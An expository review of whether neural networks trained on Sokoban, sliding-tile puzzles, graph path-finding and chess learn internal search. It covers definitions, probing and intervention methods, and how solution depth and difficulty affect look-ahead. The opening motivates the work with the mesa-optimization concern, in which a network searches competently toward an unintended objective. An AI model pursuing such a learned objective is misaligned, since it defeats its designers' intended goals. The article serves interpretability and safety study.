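# How solution depth, sparse reward and puzzle difficulty affect whether neural networks learn to search

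## Learned search and the puzzles used to look for it

Learned search is search that a neural network develops in training without being programmed to do it. For decades, chess programs have searched by generating possible lines of play, judging where each one leads and picking the best. A network rewarded only for solving puzzles might learn to do something similar in its internal computations, or it might use rules of thumb that turn a picture of the board directly into a move. To find out which, researchers train small networks on small puzzles, make the puzzles longer or harder or withhold the reward until the end, and test whether the trained networks look ahead.

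Much of the interest in learned search comes from a worry about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is an optimizer in this sense, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. Training selects for networks that score well on the training tasks, and more than one objective can lead to high scores. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in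 mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to navigate to doors or to red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with blue doors and some other red object. A network that searches could navigate competently to the wrong object in that maze, while one that relies on rules of thumb might just get lost.

So it matters what sort of training produces search, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought this was very poorly understood. They also insisted that whether a system searches depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle because its designer optimized it to, but the cap itself runs no optimization. By the same reasoning, a high score on a puzzle does not show that a network searches. Finding search would not settle the safety question either, because Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or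 sufficient for a coherent objective.

### The puzzles

In Sokoban, a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes around a grid of floor and wall squares until every box stands on a target square. The keeper moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond is free of walls and other boxes. The game is hard because boxes cannot be pulled. A box in a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices. Most of the Sokoban experiments use Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released alongside their agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid.

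A smaller position is enough for the definitions. It follows a pattern that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built into a set of test levels for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The `#` signs are walls, `@` is the player, `A` and `B` are boxes, and `1` and `2` are targets.

```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @A1  B2#
#   ######
##########
```

The player can push box A in three directions. Pushing it right puts it on target 1 but blocks the corridor, so the player can no longer get behind box B. Pushing it down traps it in a corner. Only pushing it up keeps the level solvable. The player then walks into the corridor, pushes B onto target 2, comes back, pushes A back down and then pushes it right onto target 1. *SokoBench* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which lowercase letters are steps without a push and capitals are pushes. The shortest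 solution is `drUrrrRllllluurDldR`, which has nineteen moves, including four pushes.

Sliding-tile puzzles are more forgiving because any move can be undone, so a mistake adds moves but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. A three-by-three frame holds eight numbered tiles and a gap, and a four-by-four frame holds fifteen tiles and a gap. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. The puzzles are difficult because solutions can require up to 31 moves on the small frame and 80 on the larger one, and because fixing one tile usually means disturbing others.

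Graph path-finding has no board. The network receives a start, a goal and a list of connections between numbered points, and has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from the start and the goal sits at the tip of one of them. All the branches look alike near the start, so the network has to connect the goal to the start through every point between them. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, pointed out that path-finding has the same form as a simple kind of proof. If mammals are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, then getting from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice can shiver" means finding a path through a graph of implications.

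### Policy, heuristic, plan and search

A policy is a rule that gives each possible move a probability, depending on what the player has observed. Every trained agent has one, however it chooses its moves. A reactive policy maps the current board to a move without representing any later move. In the position above, it might be "a box stands next to a target and the player stands behind it, so push". That rule works in many levels, but here it loses on the first move.

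A heuristic is a way of judging a move or a position that takes little computation and doesn't use look-ahead, which means computing the consequences of future steps before choosing the current one. Programs that solve sliding-tile puzzles have long used the total distance of the tiles from their proper places. A network can also learn heuristics, and some are good. For example, "Never push a box into a corner without a target, and keep the mouth of a corridor clear while a target further in is empty" is enough to find the right first push in the diagram. But if the corridor had a side door between target 1 and box B, pushing A straight onto its target would be harmless, and the heuristic would still rule it out.

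*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives testable definitions of plans and search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read those actions from the network's current internal state with fair accuracy, and if altering the state changes the actions to match. For example, a network has a plan if, before the player has moved, its state already encodes "box A up, box B right, box A down, box A right", and overwriting the first item makes the player push box A elsewhere. Having a plan does not show that the network searched for it, since a good enough heuristic could produce the whole route in one go.

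They define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. In the example, a searching network would represent one plan that begins with A going right and another that begins with A going up, compute that the first leaves B out of reach, and choose the second. The plans may be fragments and the evaluation may be rough, as long as the network compares alternatives. Look-ahead is a broader notion. A network that follows a single line of play and detects that the corridor ends up blocked has looked ahead, even if it didn't compare that line with any other.

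Bush and colleagues put three conditions on planning instead: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but they can differ on a network that forms one route, detects a fault and repairs it. That network meets all three of Bush's conditions, but whether it searches under the other definitions depends on whether the faulty and repaired routes count as competitors. This ambiguity has mattered in practice. Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network does not search explicitly. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the same network and found behaviour much closer to explicit search: it extends fragments of routes, prunes bad ones and lets the stronger of two suppress the weaker.

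Guez and colleagues had avoided such disputes by defining planning through behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planning algorithm almost perfectly, just because of how it works internally. That is a fair challenge for someone who wants a capable agent, but a behavioural definition helps less with mesa-optimizers, where the question is how the network works internally.

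### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more. The quantity it learns to increase is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} R_{t'}$$

Here $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Taufeeque and colleagues' setup, the agent's reward is 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps.

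In the diagram's level, the discount determines whether the full solution or the greedy push has the higher return. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the nineteen-move solution returns 12 minus 1.9, or 10.1. The greedy push earns 1 immediately but leaves the level unsolvable, and the remaining step penalties bring its return to -11. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the large reward at move nineteen shrinks to almost nothing, so the full solution is worth about -0.03 and the greedy push about 0.5. Training with that discount would not reward an agent for learning to look ahead to the end of the corridor, even if it were able to.

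The networks that play Sokoban have two outputs, a policy and an estimate of the return, called the value. Training makes a move more likely in similar situations if it leads to a higher return than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if it leads to a lower one. The weights change in the direction of $(G_t - v_t)\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$, where $G_t$ is the return, $v_t$ is the estimate and $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the move. This is model-free reinforcement learning, meaning the agent has no explicit model of how the board responds to its moves. A model-based system such as DeepMind's MuZero learns such a model and uses it to run a search algorithm supplied by its designers. Researchers looking for learned search prefer model-free training because no search algorithm is built in, so any they find must have come from training.

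### Transformers and the single forward pass

The graph experiments mostly use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, or here the numbered points of a graph) and processes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the sequence. Transformers are usually trained on next-token prediction, in which the network assigns a probability to each possible next token and training raises the probability of the correct one. In a path-finding problem, the sequence contains the graph's connections, the start and the goal, and the next token is the first point on the path.

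A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, from input to prediction, and the number of layers limits how many computations can happen in sequence within it. A language model that writes out its reasoning can get past this limit because each token it writes allows another forward pass. Path-finding experiments of this kind don't let the model write out its reasoning, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single forward pass.

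Saparov and colleagues traced the computations of transformers that had learned to search graphs. They found that the networks store, for each point in the graph, a set of points reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If the network has established that point 3 is reachable from 1 and point 5 from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The number of steps covered can therefore double with every layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly proves that for any number of layers $k \ge 3$, there is a transformer that performs a depth-first search and, before each move, checks whether the goal lies within $L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps. This radius is 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight.

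The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Xu and colleagues emphasize this distinction between a network's capacity to represent a strategy and its ability to discover one. Much of the experimental work on harder training concerns networks that failed to discover a strategy despite having more than enough capacity to represent one.

### The DRC

Sokoban research has settled on a different design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each time step to the next. In a ConvLSTM, this state has the layout of the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. A DRC stacks $D$ ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack $N$ times for every move. Most studies use DRC(3,3), whose three layers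 run three times, so nine layers of computation precede each move. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 64 numbers per square in each layer's state (32 for the LSTM's memory cell and 32 for its output) and about 1.29 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

Two features make the DRC a natural place to look for search. It runs the same layers repeatedly, which suits a procedure that repeats one operation, such as extending a path by one more square. Its state also persists between moves, so the network can continue a half-finished plan at the next step instead of starting over. Nothing in the design requires the network to search or to keep a plan, and Guez and colleagues deliberately left out the tree-shaped or simulation-like structures that earlier planning networks contained.

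### Three ways to measure look-ahead

A persistent state makes a simple test possible. The experimenter gives the agent "thinking steps" by holding it still for a few steps at the start of a level, so that the network keeps computing while the board stays the same, and then lets it play. If the agent now solves levels it used to fail, the network has used the extra computation. The diagram's pattern comes from a set of 200 corridor levels. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solves none of these levels when it has to move at once, and the great majority when it gets thinking steps first.

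A gain of that kind could come from comparing plans, or from extracting increasingly elaborate features of the current board, as a deeper network without any plan might do. If there is no gain, the levels may have been too easy to leave room for improvement, or the agent may already be giving itself extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, which lowers its reward, and that its plan improves faster while it is circling.

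A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal state. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The smallest probes take as input only the 32 memory-cell numbers that one layer holds for the square. They have 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by themselves. The team also trained matching probes on the raw picture of the board. These did far worse, so the information must come from the network's own computation.

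A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In careful studies, researchers therefore follow the probe with an intervention. They edit the internal state so that the probe's reading changes, and watch whether the agent's behaviour changes too. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, one probe predicted the player's own future path fairly well (an F1 score of 72, where 100 is perfect), yet editing the state along that probe's direction redirected the player only 7 percent of the time. The probe for box movements scored 86, and editing along it worked in 49 percent of cases, so the agent apparently acts on a plan for the boxes.

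A probe combined with an intervention gives the best available evidence for a plan in the sense defined above, but weaker evidence for search, because the network may have formed a causally effective plan without considering alternatives. This method also finds only what researchers think to test for. When Bush and colleagues probed for "the move the agent will make in $n$ steps", they found little, although the same network encodes its plan square by square. Someone who had tried only the first probe might have concluded that there was no plan. Reading the mechanism from the weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in 2025, avoids part of this problem but takes a great deal of work, even for one small network.

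Researchers can also test for search without examining a network's internals, by training it on puzzles up to a certain depth and testing it on deeper ones. A network that has memorized answers, or learned a separate trick for each depth, should fail on any puzzle deeper than those it trained on, whereas one that repeats a general step should solve some deeper puzzles. A transformer that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs needing up to 12 steps of look-ahead also solved graphs needing 13 and 14, but none needing more. Failure beyond a certain depth may mean that the network never learned the general procedure, or only that it had too few layers. Success on deeper puzzles doesn't prove that a network searches, because a shortcut that ignores depth works at every depth. For example, in a star graph whose branches contain just two points each, the right answer is the point directly connected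 to the goal, which a network can find by matching patterns, so Xu and colleagues left those graphs out.

### Changing one thing in training

To learn how harder training affects look-ahead, researchers have to train several networks on tasks that differ in one property, keep the architecture and amount of training fixed, and measure look-ahead in each. Testing a finished network on harder puzzles only shows how far its existing abilities extend. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on three kinds of graphs, one kind per network: random graphs, which rarely require more than one or two steps of look-ahead; star graphs; and balanced graphs, constructed so that every depth was equally common and simple heuristics did not work. They then tested each network on new graphs of all three kinds, and the one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all of them. Xu and colleagues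 varied the depth, training each network on star graphs of a single depth so that none could learn shallow cases first and progress to deeper ones.

Changing only one property of a puzzle is hard. A Sokoban level with a longer solution usually also gives its main reward later, and an untrained agent is less likely to solve it by chance. Lengthening the branches of a star graph also adds points and makes the input longer. Xu and colleagues could partly separate the effects because they varied both the number of branches and their length, and the two kinds of failure looked different. The first step for their small transformer was learning to name any neighbour of the start, which is right one time in $k$ when there are $k$ branches. With ten branches, it did not learn even this. With few but long branches, it learned to guess a neighbour but then only memorized its training graphs, without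 ever finding the path.

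## Why longer and harder tasks might favour learned search

Tic-tac-toe doesn't call for search. A few simple rules give perfect play, so training has no reason to produce anything more elaborate. Hubinger and colleagues contrasted it with chess and Go, where the best programs of 2019 all ran a search at every move, and argued that some tasks push training towards networks that search for themselves. Applied to puzzles, their argument has four steps:

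1. A network cannot solve varied puzzles with long chains of dependent moves by memorizing responses.
2. A compact procedure that works out each answer at decision time takes less to represent than a great many special rules.
3. Training can find such a procedure.
4. The procedure is search.

Each step is open to a serious objection.

### Variety and memorized responses

Hubinger and colleagues supported the idea with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ instances, each of which needs its own policy. Bits that go into tuning responses have to be shared among all $N$ instances. Alternatively, training can build a network that performs $x$ bits of optimization itself on whichever instance it meets, which costs $f(x)$ bits. Each instance then receives

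$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this largest. For a smoothly rising cost, that is the point where $f'(x) = N$: one more bit of search is worth building as long as it costs less than $N$ bits of training. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. With ten instances the best $x$ is 5, and tuning supplies almost 1,000 bits per instance. With a hundred instances the best $x$ is 50, and tuning supplies only 75.

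This formula doesn't include length, so length matters only if longer puzzles are also more varied, as they often are. In Sokoban, lengthening a corridor adds moves but no decisions, while adding a box multiplies the number of positions that require different moves. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) makes the related point that the mapping from states to best actions can become more complex as the horizon (the number of steps to the goal) grows, so that a policy has trouble fitting it even when learning from a perfect value function.

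This step omits a third possibility, that a network learns heuristics instead of memorizing or searching. Training may build the planning into those heuristics, leaving nothing to work out at decision time. The best evidence comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score 15.3 billion moves and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the scores. The transformer played whichever legal move it scored highest, with no search algorithm attached. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it had not memorized most of the answers.

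Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, state the objection mathematically. Their agent can use a turn for a "thought action", which changes its internal state but nothing in the world. They prove that an optimal policy never takes thought actions, because the agent could immediately make the move that the thinking leads to and collect its discounted reward sooner. In their example, an agent on a line of ten positions at first thinks before it moves. After four rounds of policy improvement it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it doesn't think at all.

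That proof concerns an agent that can store the right move for every position, which is possible with ten positions but not with the vast number in chess or Sokoban. It also assumes that thinking uses up a turn, while computation inside a forward pass does not. The chess transformer has no search algorithm in its design, but its layers may still learn to carry out a search. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller version and held the number of weights fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7 percent with two layers and 81.3 percent with sixteen. They suggested that deeper networks may be able to carry out more steps of an iterative computation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports causal evidence of look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess program. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead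 behavior of chess neural networks*, found that this network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Leela learned its moves from the output of a tree search, and it seems to have done so partly by developing look-ahead inside the network, so it is weak evidence about what reward alone would produce.

### Compact procedures and limited time

A network trained on a single long maze could store every turn. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a general maze-solving program has a shorter description than that list of turns, so a training process that favours short descriptions strongly enough might find a network that solves all mazes. The general program's description is shorter only when there is shared structure to exploit, because random noise can't be compressed.

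But a short program can take a long time to run. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation before every move, which limits how far ahead it can look. An ordinary feedforward network also loses some of the saving in description length, because it has to store the repeated step again in each layer. Hubinger and colleagues accepted much of this. They expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance, and they expected the same effect from the usual practice of spending vastly more computation on training a network than on running it. They also expected memory that persists between steps to ease the limits on computation.

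Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that limits on computation can decide whether a policy generalizes to longer tasks. They model a policy as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, which reads the state as a string of $n$ bits and outputs one of two actions. A policy is $g$-bounded if it always answers within $g(n)$ steps, and every policy's program has to fit within one fixed maximum length. Take two time limits $g(n)$ and $t(n)$ (both "time-constructible", a technical condition that ordinary functions meet), with $g(n)$ growing more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$. The theorem states that there is a goal-reaching task with two properties:

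- Some optimal policy runs within a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps.
- The best $g$-bounded policy does exactly as well as the optimal one on every training task, but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many test tasks with longer horizons.

A companion theorem without the split between training and testing shows that, for the same pair of limits, there is a task on which every $g$-bounded policy earns arbitrarily less than the optimal one.

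The proof builds a task designed to make fast policies fail. Each state is a string containing a program's code followed by padding. If the program is fast enough, the correct action is the opposite of what it would output on that string. A correct action removes one bit of padding, and a wrong one ends the episode with no reward. A $g$-bounded policy must therefore fail on any sufficiently long string that contains its own code, while a slower policy has time to run the code and reverse the answer. The training strings are all shorter than some limit, so there are finitely many, and a policy can in effect memorize them and answer in constant time.

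This result shows what policies can do, but not which policy training would produce. An agent with more time could still use the memorizing policy, which earns full reward in training. The correct procedure here is also not a search, because it runs one program and reverses its output.

The experiments are closer to ordinary puzzles. Ghugare and colleagues built a network whose central block runs $N$ times before each move, reusing the same weights. They compared it with a plain feedforward network of similar size and with a residual network, a deep feedforward design. The residual network did at least as much computation and had up to five times as many weights. The Boxpick tasks resemble Sokoban, except that the agent picks boxes up instead of pushing them. In some versions, the agent trained on levels with only one or two of four boxes off their targets and was tested on levels with all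 four off. In others, it trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the player has to reach a given pattern. The agent trained on short tasks and was tested on longer ones. A further 25 tasks involved navigation and robotic manipulation, which the agents learned from fixed datasets.

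On the hardest Boxpick and manipulation tasks, going from one repetition to ten raised performance as much as tenfold. On the training tasks for a four-by-five Lights Out board, the repeating network succeeded 72.3 percent of the time, while the feedforward and residual networks each succeeded less than 2 percent of the time. On the longer test tasks, it beat the feedforward network on every task and the residual network on four (out of five according to a figure caption, out of six according to the text). However, the order of presses doesn't matter in Lights Out, and solving a set of linear equations is enough to find a solution, so a network could learn to solve longer instances without searching.

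Two later studies address limited computation in Sokoban. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer block that learned nothing meaningful on Boxoban when it ran once per move. When the same block could run up to sixteen times per move, it reached roughly twice the success rate of a network with sixteen separate blocks and sixteen times the weights. This is good evidence for the claim about compactness, because the larger network did worse with at least as much computation available. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared agents that carry their internal state from one move to the next with agents that don't. Agents with a carried state needed only two to four layers for their best performance, while those without it needed more layers and still scored lower. An agent that carries its state can continue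 a computation while it makes easy moves, so a fixed amount of computation per move doesn't mean a fixed amount per puzzle. In Sokoban, though, it has to finish the relevant part before the first push it can't undo.

### Whether training gets there

Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and a network with half of a search algorithm may score no better than one with none. Hubinger and colleagues called this the problem of reachability. A network that searches may perform very well but still be out of reach if the networks between it and the current one all perform badly. Hanna and Corrado prove a version of this for their thinking agent. A round of policy improvement introduces a thought action only if the agent's existing policy already does better from the internal state that the thought leads to. In the ten-position example, thinking helped early because Hanna and Corrado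 had given the second internal state a policy that walked straight to the goal. Xu and colleagues' transformers failed to discover strategies that they had the capacity to represent, which suggests that the problem is real.

The toy model takes the difficulty of building a searcher, $f(x)$, to be roughly the same in every environment. Hubinger and colleagues noted that this is reasonable if environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, but less so if they differ in how hard optimizing is. Greater depth plausibly makes search more valuable once the network has learned it, but also makes the first useful piece of search harder to find, so the assumption may be less accurate for deeper puzzles. The model can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

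The best reply is that a network can learn search gradually. One step of look-ahead solves some puzzles and two steps solve more, so if the training set contains shallow puzzles, each small improvement brings more reward. The DRC did learn to form plans when trained on levels of mixed difficulty. Ghugare and colleagues also showed that a weak agent's experience can be good enough to learn from. They let a network with one repetition per move play Boxpick, then trained a second network, with five repetitions, only on the data the first one collected. The second network performed much better, so the first had been limited more by lack of computation than by poor data. Extra computation was not sufficient by itself, because the gains were smaller when they replaced the central block with a residual one and repeated it just as often.

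### Whether the procedure is search

Even if training finds a compact, general procedure, that procedure might not be search. For example, you can solve any maze without loops by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until only the route from start to finish remains. This method is short, repeats one step and works for routes of any length, but it never compares two routes. Similarly, a network could keep a single plan and repair it wherever it fails.

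Success on longer tasks does not show that a network has learned to search. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy that is "invariant to planning" succeeds at distant goals after training only on nearby ones. Roughly, such a policy takes the same action whether its target is the final goal or a waypoint on the way there, and it does not need to compare routes when it acts.

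Defenders of the argument can answer that mazes and Lights Out have special structure, and that such methods should be scarcer in harder games. Taufeeque and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently as boards grow. This supports the argument only weakly, because the networks train on small boards, where good heuristics and local repairs may work well. There is also limited direct evidence that the networks compare alternatives. The 2024 study of Leela followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz did find evidence that Leela considers several lines, but there is little evidence that the DRC compares whole plans.

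### Three rival predictions

If all four steps hold, training on harder puzzles should produce search. If heuristics are enough to solve the puzzles, it should produce shortcuts, and if the network can't learn the search procedure, it should produce nothing useful. If researchers train one network per puzzle depth and change nothing else, the three hypotheses predict different patterns as depth increases.

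| Hypothesis | Score on new puzzles of the training depth | Look-ahead inside the network | Benefit from thinking steps | Score on puzzles deeper than those in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | High until the network runs out of computation | Extends further as training gets deeper | Largest on deep puzzles | High for some way, then falling |
| Shortcut | High while the pattern it relies on is present | Stays short | Little or none | Depends on the pattern, whatever the depth |
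| No learning | Falls to the level of guessing, even if the network has memorized its training puzzles | None | None | Level of guessing |

Different hypotheses may be right at different depths. Shortcuts could be enough for shallow puzzles, search could help at moderate depth, and training might fail to find any method that works on deeper puzzles. In that case, researchers who tested only two depths could find that difficulty promotes search or that it prevents it, depending on which two they picked.

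A single network can also combine search-like computation with heuristics that override it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would choose at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network against that preference recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. A researcher who looked only at the final moves would have counted these puzzles as failures to look ahead.

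## Solution length, look-ahead depth and difficulty

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, roughly four million times as many as the 15-puzzle (the four-by-four sliding-tile puzzle), which has about 1.0 × 10¹³. Yet according to Takano's *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), no position of the cube is more than 26 quarter turns from the goal, while some positions of the 15-puzzle are 80 moves away. Which puzzle is harder therefore depends on whether we count positions or moves to the goal. The same is true of the puzzles researchers use to train networks, so a result about "harder training" is hard to interpret unless we know which quantity the researchers changed.

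### Solution length and branching factor

Solution length is the number of moves in the shortest solution, and it depends on what counts as a move. The two-box Sokoban level in the earlier diagram takes nineteen moves but only four pushes, and a longer corridor between target 1 and box B would add moves without adding pushes.

The branching factor is the number of options at each step. The cube allows twelve quarter turns, while the 15-puzzle allows two to four moves, depending on where the gap is. If every step offers $b$ options, there are $b^d$ sequences of $d$ moves. Ten moves give about 62 billion sequences with twelve options per step, but only 59,049 with three. The cube can therefore have far more positions than the 15-puzzle within far fewer moves of the goal.

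Long solutions aren't always hard to find. In the 15-puzzle, even counting the misplaced tiles gives some guidance. Each move shifts one tile, so a position with nine misplaced tiles is at least nine moves from the goal. This guidance is rough because the count never exceeds 15 and a good move can raise it.

A network can learn much better guidance. Takano scrambled the solved puzzle at random 100 million times and trained a network to predict the last move of each scramble. To solve a new position, a program undid the predicted moves one by one. It solved all 500 test positions even when it kept only one candidate sequence and never considered an alternative. When it kept 65,536 candidates at every step, all 500 solutions were also the shortest possible. The same positions are therefore much easier if any solution will do. (The network may still look ahead within its own layers, which Takano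 did not test.)

Taufeeque and colleagues built Sokoban levels with long solutions and hardly any choices. The boxes start on the left, the targets are on the right, and the only route between them zig-zags through vertical lanes. Their DRC(3,3) network, which had trained on 10-by-10 levels, solved every zig-zag level up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes. It failed on levels of 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. In these larger levels it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route. Board size probably doesn't explain the failures, because the same network solved an ordinary 18-by-21 level.

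The DRC's original output stage accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so for the zig-zag test the team replaced it with probes that read the next move from the network's internal state. The probes predicted moves with 77.9 percent accuracy on medium-difficulty levels, and their errors may account for some of the failures. The test also varied length only after training, and a network trained on long zig-zags might do better or learn something else.

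### Solver effort

Another way to measure difficulty is to run a conventional search program and count the positions it has to examine. The usual choice is A*, an algorithm that ranks each position by

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of the number still needed. At each step A* expands the position with the lowest $f$, which means generating every position one move away from it. If $h$ never overestimates, the first solution that A* expands is a shortest one.

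Taufeeque and colleagues ran A* on Sokoban levels with a simple estimate that adds up the number of squares from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes.

In the diagram's level, both boxes start one square from a target, so $h = 2$, although the solution takes nineteen moves. The greedy push of box A reduces $h$ to 1, so A* tries it before the correct first move. A* must also expand every position with $f$ below 19 before it can finish, including all 39 positions that can follow the greedy push, none of which leads to a solution. A program that recognized blocked corridors would discard all 39 at once.

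Search effort thus depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. Takano compared three solvers on the same 1,000 scrambled cubes. An optimal solver that used 182 gigabytes of memory expanded an average of 2.05 million positions per cube. Takano's method, at its widest setting, expanded 4.18 million, and DeepCubeA, an earlier solver based on deep learning, expanded 8.19 million. The three solvers' average solution lengths differed by less than one move.

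Ranking levels by the number of positions A* expands can give a different order from ranking them by solution length. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded how many thinking steps the DRC needed before it could solve each level. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions, but the number of thinking steps had little relation to the number of positions A* expanded. They took this as a sign that the DRC works differently from A*. A researcher who graded the levels only by A* effort might have concluded that extra thinking helps no more on hard levels than on easy ones.

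### Look-ahead depth

Look-ahead depth is the number of steps a solver must examine before it can tell the correct first move from a wrong one. For graphs, Saparov and colleagues define it as

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

Here $P$ is the path from the start to the goal, and $|P|$ is its number of steps. The $S_i$ are the other paths from the start, which share only the starting point with $P$. The formula takes a minimum because a solver can find the correct first move in two ways. It can follow the right path to the goal, or follow every wrong path to its end and choose the path that remains.

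Their example is the small proof about Alice from the introduction, with a wrong path added:

```
mammal -> warm-blooded -> can shiver   (goal)
mammal -> has fur      -> sheds
```

Both paths have two steps, so $L = \min\{2, 2\} = 2$. If the goal lies 20 steps beyond "can shiver", the solution is 22 steps long, but $L$ is still 2 because a solver can reject the fur branch after two steps. If the fur branch also grows to 22 steps, $L$ rises to 22 while the solution length stays the same. Without the fur branch, the solver has nothing to decide, so $L$ is zero for a path of any length.

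A large graph can therefore be a shallow problem. Saparov and colleagues generated ten million random graphs of up to 41 points and calculated $L$ for each. Most had a depth of 1 or 2, greater depths were exponentially rarer, and depths above 6 were possible but "astronomically unlikely". Training a network on such graphs gives it varied examples but almost no deep problems.

Their balanced graphs avoid this by fixing $L$ in advance. The generator builds a chain of $L$ steps from start to goal and attaches wrong branches of $L$ or $L+1$ steps to the start. A network could still exploit the fact that the start is the only point with no incoming connection, so the generator adds a chain leading into it. The generator then adds more points with random connections so that the number of connections a point has reveals little.

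Even this design does not vary depth alone, because the number of wrong branches has to fall as the look-ahead gets deeper. A graph of 41 points has room for seven wrong branches of five steps each, but only one of twenty steps.

Star graphs are the simplest deep problems. Xu and colleagues write $G(k,m)$ for a star with $k$ branches of $m$ points each, which has $km + 1$ points. $G(2,6)$ has only 13 points, but both branches are six steps long, so $L = 6$. At the same depth, searching forward takes more work than searching back from the goal, because a forward solver has to follow all $k$ branches at once, while a backward solver follows a single chain of $m$ steps.

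$L$ can also overstate what a puzzle requires. In a star with two-point branches, $L$ is 2, but a network can solve the puzzle just by naming the goal's neighbour. A transformer also doesn't need $L$ layers, because the number of steps it can trace can double with each layer.

Sokoban has no agreed formula for look-ahead depth, because the depth needed depends on what the player can recognize along the way. In the diagram's level, a player who knows that a box in the corridor's entrance cuts off everything beyond it can reject the greedy push by looking one move ahead. A player who recognizes only solved levels must check all 39 positions that can follow the push before rejecting it. If a network learns during training to recognize more kinds of lost position, it needs less look-ahead on the same level.

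### The effective horizon

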